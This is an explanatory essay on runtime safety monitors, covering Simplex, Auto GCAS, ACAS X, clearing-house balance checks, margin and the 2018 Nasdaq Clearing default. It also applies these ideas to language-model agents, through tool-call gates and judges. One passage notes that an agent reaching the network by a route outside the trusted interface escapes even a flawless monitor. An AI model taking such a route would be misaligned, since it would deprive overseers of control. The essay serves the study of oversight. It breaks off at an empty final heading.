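# What can check an AI system when the harm depends on meaning: simple monitors, checkable rules and language models as judges

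## What a safety monitor does and why simple ones are trusted

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system and can block, replace or report its actions. Aircraft and nuclear plants rely on safety monitors, and developers now put them around language-model agents, which are programs that take instructions in ordinary language and then send e-mails, edit files or move money. The monitors that engineers trust most are much simpler than the machines they watch, and they check something an instrument can measure.

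Some harms have no such measurement. A monitor can check whether an aircraft is below 100 metres by comparing the altimeter's reading with one number, and an engineer can examine every possible result of that comparison. But whether an e-mail betrays a confidence depends on who told the sender what, on what understanding, and on who will read the message. Two sensible people who knew the whole history might still disagree.

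Engineers add monitors because they cannot fully verify the main system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the technique, advises against a monitor where exhaustive verification is possible, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail. Such verification is mostly not yet possible for systems that learn from data, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends monitors backed by verified safe controllers.

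### The parts of a monitored system

The system that a safety monitor watches is called the *controller*. It may be an autopilot, a trading program, a language-model agent or a person. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify that the patient will press it only when it is safe, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

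An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at every moment and that the monitor can test from data it has, such as "total paid today is at most the cap". It should be chosen so that the monitor can act in time to keep it true. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall. "The car has not hit the wall" is a poor invariant because it still holds when the car is two feet away at 100 miles per hour and braking can no longer prevent a crash. The useful invariant is that the car can still stop before the wall. If *v* is the car's speed, *d* its distance from the wall and *a* its strongest braking, the monitor must keep *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, which requires applying the brakes before the two sides become equal.

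The braking is the *fallback*, the safe action that takes effect when the monitor intervenes. An aircraft's fallback may be a pull-up, and a software agent's may be a refusal or a question to the user.

A *gate* is a monitor that decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect. Industry has long used gates, called interlocks. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), mentions one that keeps a shield door shut while gamma radiation behind it is high. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines a gate for language-model agents. When an agent asks to use a tool, such as a function that sends mail, the monitor takes its current state, the tool's name and the call's arguments as input. It returns "Allowed" or "Denied" and a new state. Without the state, a gate couldn't enforce a daily spending cap, because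 it would check each small payment without counting the earlier ones.

Some monitors contain a *judge*, a learned model, often a language model, that decides whether an action or text is harmful. A judge can be wrong. An invariant check can also be wrong if a sensor is faulty, but a verified check given correct data returns what its designers specified, and a judge has no such assurance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for vetting the changes that AI agents make to cloud infrastructure, separates enforcement from judgment. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but the verdict on whether a change is sensible is still probabilistic.

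The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the monitor's guarantee to hold. It includes sensors, maps, the operating system and the wiring, and is usually much larger than the monitor. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, treats input checking as a separate function that must ensure the monitor and the fallback receive the right data and that the data is trustworthy. For software agents, the base also includes the route by which actions reach the world. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) limits its claim to actions that pass through a trusted interface. If an agent finds another way to the network, even a flawless monitor cannot check the actions it takes that way.

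### Two ways to be wrong

A check that either allows or blocks an action has four possible outcomes.

| | The action is harmless | The action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor allows it** | Correct pass | Miss |
| **The monitor blocks it** | False block | Correct block |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless cases that it stops. The two rates have different denominators, so when harm is rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. The monitor stops nine harmful actions and lets one through. It also stops about 100 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocks are mistakes.

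People soon lose patience with a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers studying the F-16's automatic ground-collision system that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and it would then prevent no collisions. With lift doors, a false alarm does little harm because there are usually stairs, but failing to detect a person in the doorway has to be very rare. The right ratio of misses to false blocks therefore varies between systems, and designers have to work out how much harm each error does in theirs.

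### The argument for simple monitors

Sha explains the appeal of simplicity with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that she has proved correct. She can use the fast one safely if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast routine finishes, the component goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the routine takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast routine does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast routine's place. He calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and it underlies the Simplex architecture for control systems.

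Both halves of the check are necessary. Without the rule against altering items, a faulty routine could pass by returning an ordered list of the wrong items.

The *simplicity premise* is the claim that a monitor deserves trust because it is simple enough to verify and fails for different reasons than the controller. Spelled out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Designers can write the hazard as a condition on things the monitor measures.
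2. That condition is small enough to verify.
3. The monitor fails for different reasons than the controller.
4. A safe fallback exists.

If all four hold, the whole system can be safe even though nobody has verified the controller. Sorting meets them more easily than most systems do. The output must contain the same items in sorted order, one pass through the list checks this, the two routines run in separate virtual machines, and bubble sort is always available as a fallback.

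When the danger in a cooling circuit is a loss of flow, ONR accepts a monitor that infers flow from the pressure difference across an orifice plate, a disc with a hole in it, because that difference is dependably related to flow. It does not accept pump speed without special justification, because a pump can turn at full speed while a closed valve stops the water, and the monitor would show no fault. When the first premise is false, verification does not help, because the monitor does exactly what its designers specified and the harm still happens. ONR also warns its inspectors that the specification is a common and easily overlooked source of error.

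The second premise is about what kind of evidence is available. Sha measures the logical complexity of a program by the number of states that someone has to check. When that number is small, a person or a proof tool can cover all of them. When it is too large, testing is what remains, and testing has a limit that Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described for the US Air Force. "Tiger teams" of specialists were trying to break into the computers of the day. A team that succeeded had found a flaw, but a team that failed would have given no basis for calling the system secure, only for saying that its security was unknown. (No team known to Anderson had failed.)

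ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, tells inspectors to assume that a safety system built on complex technology may fail in the order of one demand in ten, which it interprets as a probability of 0.3, unless the operator can justify a better figure. In the same guide, the best class of safety system fails between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The figure for complex technology is a cautious default, not a measured failure rate, but it shows how much less one regulator trusts a device it cannot fully understand.

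The third premise, independence, fails most clearly when one faulty altimeter feeds both the autopilot and its monitor. The autopilot flies too low because it has the wrong height, and the monitor raises no alarm for the same reason. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that nothing that causes the watched system to fail should also disable the monitor. ONR gives a protection system no credit if a single failure could both start the accident and disable the protection. Simplicity helps because a small device shares fewer parts and assumptions with a large one, and a very small device might contain no design fault. But it does not guarantee independence, since two quite different programs can still rely on the same inaccurate map.

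Detecting danger accurately is useless if the fallback can't prevent the harm, as when a car is already two feet from a wall. Brat and Pai want designers to verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor might invoke it, and ONR wants evidence that the plant will then stay safe for long enough to bring in other measures. A fallback can also be safe against one hazard and dangerous in another. ONR's example is a seat-belt buckle that is most likely to fail by staying closed, which protects the passenger in a collision but traps them if there is a fire afterwards. Unlike aircraft, software agents can often simply stop, but an agent that stops halfway through a payroll run leaves half the staff unpaid.

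When all four premises hold, Hobbs and colleagues explain, the monitor's designers can ignore everything the controller does to perform well. Verification therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. Engineers disagree about how far a monitor justifies using a controller that nobody has assured. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 advocates monitors around functions that have not gone through the traditional development checks. Brat and Pai keep those checks, arguing that safety is a property of the integrated system and that the monitor and controller may interact in ways neither designer foresaw. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the standard also warns against using a monitor to make up for poor design.

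### Three meanings of "simple"

Engineers use "simple" for at least three properties of a monitor, and a monitor can have one without the others. A person may be able to state its *rule* briefly and precisely. The *mechanism* that evaluates the rule may have few parts and few states. The *range of cases* the monitor encounters may be narrow.

A lift that cannot open its doors while moving follows a simple rule, enforced by a simple mechanism. A list of 50,000 forbidden e-mail addresses is a long rule, but the mechanism is still simple because a program only has to look an address up. "Do not betray a confidence" is shorter than either rule, but a mechanism that could apply it would be much harder to build.

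Range is the easiest property to overlook. Even "the aircraft is below 100 metres" describes a hazard only some of the time, since it is true during every landing. The designers of the F-16 system therefore prevented the automatic pull-up from activating during landings, during aerial refuelling and at very low speeds. These few exclusions were enough because a fighter aircraft does a limited number of things near the ground, and instruments can distinguish most of them.

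Agents that work from ordinary language have no comparable list of possible failures. *ProbGuard* (2025) contrasts traditional software, which is designed from explicit specifications, with agents, which interpret a goal stated in words and may misread it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that the possible failures of such agents are open-ended, so nobody can list them all at design time. That seems right for an agent with general access to a computer, but less obviously right for one that can only issue refunds. Limiting what an agent can do also narrows the range of cases its monitor has to cover.

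### Harms that depend on meaning

A *semantic harm* is a harm that an observer can recognise only from meaning, intent, consent or context, not from a measurable quantity alone. The same words or payment may be harmful in one setting and welcome in another.

Suppose an assistant sends the message "the biopsy came back positive". Sending it to the patient's surgeon is part of the assistant's job, but sending it to the patient's employer would disclose a medical secret. Whether the message is harmful depends on the recipient's relation to the patient and on what the patient has allowed. A list of permitted addresses captures only part of this. For example, it wouldn't record that the patient had told a colleague about the illness and asked her to keep it from the manager.

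Suppose a user asks an agent to "sort out the trip to Lisbon", and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for £400. The bank's record of the payment is the same whether the user wanted a purchase or a list of options. Whether the user agreed to the purchase depends on the wording of the request, earlier instructions, and what both sides could reasonably take for granted. A spending cap would limit the loss but could not show whether the user had agreed to spend anything.

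Help with a weapon is even harder for a monitor to recognize. A question about how to keep a dangerous bacterium alive in storage may come from a hospital technician or from someone who means to hurt people, and the useful answer may be the same for both. The harm depends on the asker's purpose and on how much the answer adds to what the asker already has, and neither is in the text of the question. Earlier questions may reveal the purpose, but if the asker spreads them over separate conversations, each conversation looks like ordinary laboratory work.

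## Aircraft: monitors that check height, speed and distance

An aircraft's instruments measure its height, speed and distance from obstacles. A monitor can use these measurements and the laws of motion to predict a collision without knowing what the pilot or autopilot intends. The usual design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* as a way to change control software while a plant is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* applied it to aerospace. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

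### How Simplex works

A Simplex system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller reads the aircraft's state and proposes a command.
2. A trusted backup controller computes its own command from the same state, so that a safe one is always ready.
3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe after the untrusted command.
4. If it could, a switch passes on the untrusted command. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

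Simplex allows an untrusted command, even a strange one, if the aircraft remains in a state from which the backup can recover. Sha points out that the monitor does not need to decide whether the command is a good one, which is often impossible to determine in a control system.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal software is new and elaborate. The secondary software uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. While the normal software is in control, it should keep the aircraft within limits the secondary software can handle.

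Designers also have to decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, the controller may immediately recreate the danger, and the system may alternate rapidly between the controller and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the backup stays in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a decision by a human operator.

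### What the standard and NASA ask of the monitor

Aviation engineers call a monitor together with the fallback it triggers *runtime assurance*. ASTM International, a standards body, published its first standard for this, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The second edition is F3269-21, and members of the working group described a draft of it in the paper *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues). The draft has four trusted components: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Each needs the level of assurance that the monitored function would need on its own. If an autopilot's job requires the strictest level, these components must reach it even though the autopilot does not.

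The draft also requires "coverage", which means that in every condition where the untrusted function will operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, the designer must build it or forbid the untrusted function from operating in that condition. For example, if the recovery manoeuvre works only above 60 m/s, the untrusted autopilot must not fly slower than that. The rule gives designers a practical way to narrow the range of cases, which is one of the three senses of "simple".

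Brat and Pai quote several requirements from F3269-21. The input manager must supply the monitor with assured data, the recovery function's output must be available when the switch selects it, and exactly one source may command the aircraft at any time. NASA also recommends that designers state safety properties precisely, in formal logic if possible, and check that the aircraft operates in the conditions they assumed. As with the car and the wall, the monitor must act while the fallback can still work, and designers can calculate when that is.

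### Calculating when to pull up

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 50 m/s. A pull-up takes effect one second after the monitor triggers it and then produces a net upward acceleration of 20 m/s².

During the one-second delay the aircraft loses 50 m. The pull-up then needs 50/20 = 2.5 seconds to stop the descent. Since the rate of descent falls steadily from 50 m/s to zero, it averages 25 m/s, and the aircraft loses another 62.5 m. If *v* is the rate of descent, *t* the delay and *a* the net upward acceleration, the height needed is

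*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 50 × 1 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 112.5 m.

The monitor must act above 112.5 m. A fixed height limit would be a poor substitute because the second term grows with the square of the speed. At 100 m/s, the same aircraft would need 350 m.

Designers also have to allow for measurement errors and the time between checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second can act up to a tenth of a second late, while the aircraft falls another 5 m. If the measurements could be wrong by 2 m/s for the rate of descent and 10 m for height, the designer would use 52 m/s in the formula and add 10 m, which raises the original 112.5 m to about 130 m. The untrusted controller might also steepen the dive during the one-second delay. If it accelerated the aircraft downwards at 10 m/s², the aircraft would lose 55 m in that second and reach 60 m/s. The pull-up would then need another 90 m, for a total of 145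 m.

| Quantity | How the designer obtains it | What the designer must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Altimeter or navigation system, with a terrain map | Largest error in the sensor and map |
| Rate of descent | Navigation sensors | Largest measurement error |
| Delay | Tests of the computer and controls | Longest delay |
| Upward acceleration | Flight tests and a model of the aircraft | Weakest pull-up the aircraft might produce |
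| Time between checks | The monitor's schedule | Longest interval |
| Controller's effect before the pull-up | Physical limits of the controls | Strongest downward acceleration |

Each quantity is either measured or has a limit, so the designer can consider the worst combination of values and prove that the rule works whatever the controller does.

NASA researchers have checked a proof of this kind by computer. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, modelled Simplex in a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They reduced the safety of the whole system to three claims:

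1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup can take over safely.
2. However the untrusted controller behaves between checks, the system stays safe and the backup can still take over when the monitor's condition fails.
3. Once the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Their example was a vehicle accelerating towards a wall. Their only assumption about its controller was a limit on acceleration. While writing the proof, they discovered that it also needed a limit on the time between checks. They found another such limit in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues), for a drone following another drone. Neither paper addresses the difficulties of installing such a system in a real aircraft, where somebody has to establish that the assumed limits are true.

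### Auto GCAS

"Controlled flight into terrain" means flying a properly working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that it accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force's F-16s have used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since late 2014 to prevent these crashes.

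Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, the system's recovery manoeuvre. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. If the path enters the buffer, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this kind of forecasting copes better with changing surroundings than a safe region calculated in advance, but becomes less accurate as the forecast gets longer. Auto GCAS limits this problem by predicting only one manoeuvre, which its designers verified beforehand and pilots already know from training.

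In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first among its requirements, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they were no longer comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still just missed the ground. The designers used the results to set a limit of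 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an intervention with less time remaining does not count as a nuisance.

Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Auto GCAS will not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. All these choices lead to some additional misses but fewer harmful or unwanted interventions. Brat and Pai observe that more false alarms may be justified when a monitor is more safety-critical, but that reasoning applies less well when the person being protected can turn the monitor off.

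The published record of saves is good, although the totals differ. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Some cases also require judgment about what would have happened without the system. The F-22 has a different version, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits it with saves in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 case definite. The article also reports that in two other incidents, over Nevada, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it, but the Safety Center still credited the software with saving their lives.

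These tallies leave out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but a count of saves alone cannot confirm this. With twelve saves, for example, the miss rate would be zero if there were no failures and one half if there were twelve.

Auto GCAS is also less simple than the pull-up formula. Lockheed Martin calls the algorithms "complex", and they depend on a terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance. But they still check a physical condition, whether a particular path meets the ground.

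### ACAS X, a complicated mechanism with a simple aim

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, is much further from a simple monitor. It advises pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either when another aircraft comes too close. Its aim of keeping aircraft apart is easy to state. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

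ACAS X selects its advice using a rule that was computed, not written by an engineer. Its developers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, then assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and changes of advice. A computer worked backwards from possible collisions to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. It stored the results in large tables, indexed by quantities such as relative height, climb rates and time to closest approach. In flight, ACAS X estimates these quantities and looks up the advice.

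Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If waiting another second adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of collision, the expected penalty for waiting is 2, so an immediate alert is better. If waiting adds only 0.005 points, the expected penalty is 0.5, and the system should wait. This example ignores the possibility that an alert will be necessary later anyway. The real calculation covers so many situations that nobody could check the table by reading it.

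The developers therefore tested ACAS X in a very large number of simulated encounters, based on models of how real aircraft fly. This let them compare its collision risk and alert rate with those of the older system, TCAS. Such simulations can test the whole process, including sensor errors and slow pilots. But their results depend on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones, and they may never produce a rare dangerous case.

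Jeannin and colleagues (2017), in *A formally verified hybrid system for safe advisories*, used formal proof instead. They derived formulas for the positions and speeds at which a piece of advice is safe, and proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the formulas with the advice from an actual version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. They also extended the analysis to cases where later advice could still prevent the collision, since pilots may receive new advice during an encounter.

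The proof showed that the formulas were correct under the model's assumptions, but it did not show that every entry in the tables was safe. It assumed that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration, that the other aircraft keeps to a steady course, and that the measured positions are accurate. The comparison still revealed problems in a mechanism too large for anyone to inspect, because "safe" had an exact geometric meaning that did not depend on the tables.

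### Physics, sensors and a fallback

All these systems rely on a model of motion that engineers agree on and can test, but the model may stop being true if the aircraft is damaged. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design no longer works. In the pull-up example, a damaged wing might reduce the net upward acceleration from 20 to 10 m/s². The aircraft would then need 175 m, so a monitor that still acted at 112.5 m would act too late.

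The systems also need trustworthy measurements. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL. If the system uses data for the wrong terrain, its result will be wrong even if its formula is correct. Auto GCAS can test whether a subsystem has failed and can reject readings outside a reasonable range, but a plausible error is harder to detect.

Finally, a safe manoeuvre has to be available. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its designers may use a circling path as the fallback. Choosing a manoeuvre is harder when there are two hazards at once, because a pull-up that clears a mountain could put the aircraft in the path of another aircraft. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System combines protection against ground and mid-air collisions to account for such conflicts. Hobbs and colleagues say that how best to design a system with several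 possible recoveries is an area of active research.

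## Clearing houses: monitors that check whether the accounts balance

A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers in a financial market and pays the winners even if the losers cannot pay. Its most basic check is to add up the positions in its own ledger and confirm that the total is zero. This is simpler than an aircraft's collision monitor, which needs sensors and a forecast.

### Why the positions sum to zero

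Suppose two companies agree today on a price for electricity next year. If the market price rises, the seller loses money, and the buyer gains only if the seller can pay. A clearing house, or central counterparty, replaces their contract with two new ones, in which it buys from the seller and sells to the buyer. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, explains that this moves the risk of non-payment from the original parties to the clearing house.

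A position is "long" if it gains when the price rises and "short" if it gains when the price falls. Every trade adds the same number of contracts to each side, so for each contract the long positions must equal the short ones. Finansinspektionen calls this a "matched book". Suppose A has bought ten contracts, six from B and four from C, and the price rises by 2.

| Member | Position | Gain or loss |
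|---|---|---|
| A | Long 10 | +20 |
| B | Short 6 | −12 |
| C | Short 4 | −8 |
| **Total** | **0** | **0** |

The clearing house collects 12 from B and 8 from C and pays 20 to A. If *qᵢ* is the position of member *i*, positive when long and negative when short, and the price changes by Δ*p*, the gains and losses add up to

Σ *qᵢ*Δ*p* = Δ*p* × Σ *qᵢ* = 0.

This is true for any change in price, so the monitor does not need a price forecast or an explanation of why prices moved. The check is also simple in each sense described earlier, because the rule is short, the mechanism only adds, and the same addition works for wheat, electricity or shares. If a clerk enters A's 10 contracts as 100 and leaves the other accounts unchanged, the positions add up to 90 instead of zero, and the clearing house knows that something is wrong.

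### What a balanced ledger leaves out

Now suppose A's trader types 100 instead of 10, and the exchange finds sellers for all 100. B is short 60 and C is short 40. When the price rises by 2, A gains 200, B loses 120 and C loses 80, so the total is still zero. If the price falls, A will lose ten times as much as it was prepared to lose, but the ledger correctly records the trade that A made by mistake.

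The accounts also balance when a trade is fraudulent. If an employee trades with a stolen password, the ledger still records both a buyer and a seller. If two traders agree on a false price to move money from one firm to another, one firm's loss equals the other's gain. The ledger balances even when both sides of a trade are missing from it.

The check cannot catch these cases because both entries for a trade come from the same record. If the record is wrong, both entries contain the same error and still agree. A balanced ledger therefore shows that the accounts are consistent, but not that anyone intended the trades or that they were lawful. To find out whether A wanted 100 contracts, somebody would have to look at A's instructions or ask A.

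The balance also does not show whether the members can pay. If B has no money, the clearing house still owes A 20 but collects only 8 from C.

### Initial margin and back-testing

Clearing houses protect themselves against non-payment with *initial margin*, collateral that each member deposits in advance. The *Primer on Initial Margin* (2025), published by CCP12, an association of clearing houses, explains that the association's clearing houses calculate margin from data such as historical prices and current positions, and recalculate and collect it at least daily. The margin has to cover any losses between a member's last payment and the time the clearing house has sold or offset the member's positions. Nobody knows how far prices will move in that time, so initial margin is a statistical estimate, and it can be too small even when the clearing house has done the arithmetic correctly.

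The international standard is in the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012), from the central banks' committee on payments (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). It requires margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of future exposure. A national standard reproduced by regalert.today specifies a "single-tailed" 99%, so only losses count. In the European rules, *Chapter VI Margins* raises the minimum to 99.5% for derivatives that firms trade privately instead of on an exchange.

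A clearing house that exactly meets the 99% standard should expect losses to exceed the margin in about one period out of 100. The percentage doesn't limit the size of the excess.

Clearing houses test their estimates by *back-testing*. They take the margin a member had deposited on a past day, use actual prices to calculate how much the member's positions then lost, and record a miss if the loss was greater than the margin. Repeating this every day for every account gives a miss rate, measured as a share of all cases tested, not only the harmful ones. The rate does not depend on anyone's opinion about what counts as harm, because the clearing house can calculate every loss from market prices and the positions in its ledger.

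The clearing house can also back-test its margins on thousands of ordinary days, without waiting for a disaster. If B had deposited 10 and its positions lost 12, the margin was too small, whether or not B paid the difference.

Over 250 trading days, a margin with exactly 99% coverage should produce an average of 2.5 misses. If the days were independent, seven or more misses would happen by chance in only about 1.4% of years, so a clearing house that found seven would have good reason to doubt its model. But large price movements tend to come close together, so the days are not independent. Several misses in one bad week are weaker evidence against the model than the same number spread over a year, but they may do more damage.

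### The Nasdaq Clearing default

In September 2018 the Norwegian trader Einar Aas lost over €100 million more than the margin he had posted at Nasdaq Clearing, a clearing house in Stockholm. He had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together, but weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart. The Bank for International Settlements describes the case in *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

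On 10 September the gap between the two prices grew by €5.56. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and 99% of daily changes had been below €1. Nasdaq Clearing had set the margin to cover a change of about €4. It demanded more collateral from Aas that day. He could not pay in full, and Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning.

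Nasdaq Clearing then held an auction among four other members. BIS reports that the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. The clearing house paid the first €7 million from its own capital and took the remaining €107 million from a €166 million fund that the other members had paid into. Nasdaq Clearing told those members that Aas's portfolio had made up less than 5% of the total initial margin for its commodity business.

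The balance invariant held, because every euro that Aas's positions lost was a gain for somebody else. The problem was that he couldn't pay. Norway's financial regulator also confirmed that he had stayed within the legal limits on the size of his position.

The estimate was too small for several reasons. Varma's *Lessons from the Nasdaq Clearing Default* quotes Nasdaq's explanation that its model covered at least 99.2% of all two-day market movements over the previous 12 months, with a further buffer of 25%. But BIS points out that Nasdaq also gave Aas a 50% discount because it assumed that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together. Suppose each half of his bet would have needed €4 of margin on its own, so the two together would need €8 without the discount and €4 with it. If both prices rise by €4, the gain on one half cancels the loss on the other, and €4 is more than enough.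 If the prices move apart by €5.56, the loss is more than the €4 of margin, though €8 would have covered it.

Nasdaq also charged nothing extra for the size of the position, although BIS says the position made up a large proportion of the Nordic power market. A large position is expensive to sell quickly because there may be few buyers. BIS compares the position with the $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate swaps that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had in London when it defaulted in 2008. Lehman's portfolio was far larger, but it was relatively balanced and part of an even larger market, and closing it used only about a third of Lehman's margin.

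Back-testing on past prices would probably not have revealed either weakness for this bet. If no daily change since 2011 had exceeded €1.60, no two-day change can have exceeded €3.20, so a margin covering €4 would have been enough every time. A test on market prices also leaves out the discount a buyer would demand to take over a very large position quickly. The clearing house therefore knows its miss rate only for losses at observed prices, not for a forced sale that has never happened. BIS's *Resilience of central counterparties (CCPs)*, guidance from CPMI and IOSCO, tells clearing houses to supplement historical data with imagined "extreme but plausible" conditions, and acknowledges that deciding what is plausible is often subjective.

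Bad luck does not fully explain the default. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many other members also lost more than their margin in the same period. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found deficiencies in how Nasdaq Clearing calculated margin and in the size of the members' fund. The regulator closed the case after the company submitted a plan to correct the deficiencies.

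### A hedge and a currency error

Nasdaq Clearing announced that it had "closed out" Aas's portfolio. Finansinspektionen found that it had instead kept the portfolio, added a second one that mirrored it, and held both until June 2019. The company's own plans had allowed two to four days after a default to close the positions in most of these contracts.

The company called the second portfolio a perfect hedge. Finansinspektionen disagreed, because some of that portfolio's contracts had different underlying assets from Aas's and the two portfolios made payments at different times. Nasdaq's own margin model still required some margin for the combination, which it would not have done if the risks had cancelled completely. In a matched book, a loss on one side of a transaction must produce an equal profit on the other side of the same transaction. This exact definition was useful because two strongly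 correlated portfolios do not meet it.

Finansinspektionen also investigated a mistake in Nasdaq Clearing's margin calculations. In 2015, electricity certificates, a kind of contract on its market, switched from euros to Swedish kronor. Staff did not convert the kronor figures to euros before offsetting them against other electricity contracts. A krona was worth about a tenth of a euro, so subtracting 100 kronor from a euro margin as if they were €100 would make the deduction about ten times too large.

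Nasdaq Clearing discovered the error in November 2018, when the error produced obviously wrong results. On 26 November its members' margins were about €50 million too low, and one member accounted for around €42 million of this. The positions still balanced, so checking that they balanced could not reveal the problem. Two specialists had been responsible for checking each other's work, but the company had kept no written description of how they did it.

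Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had neither evaluated nor established a causal link between this error and Aas's default, although some reports had connected the two. It fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million for its failings, and an appeal court reduced the fine to SEK 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. The case then went to Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court.

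### Limits on orders before they reach the market

A trade reaches a clearing house only after it has been made, so a check meant to stop an order that is ten times too large has to act before the order reaches the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires such checks under Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that they should limit the losses a broker could suffer through its access to the markets.

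The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker as a whole over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, either singly or over a short period
- reject orders that appear to be duplicates.

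The second and third controls address mistakes that would still leave the ledger balanced. The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot operate the controls that check their own orders. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital

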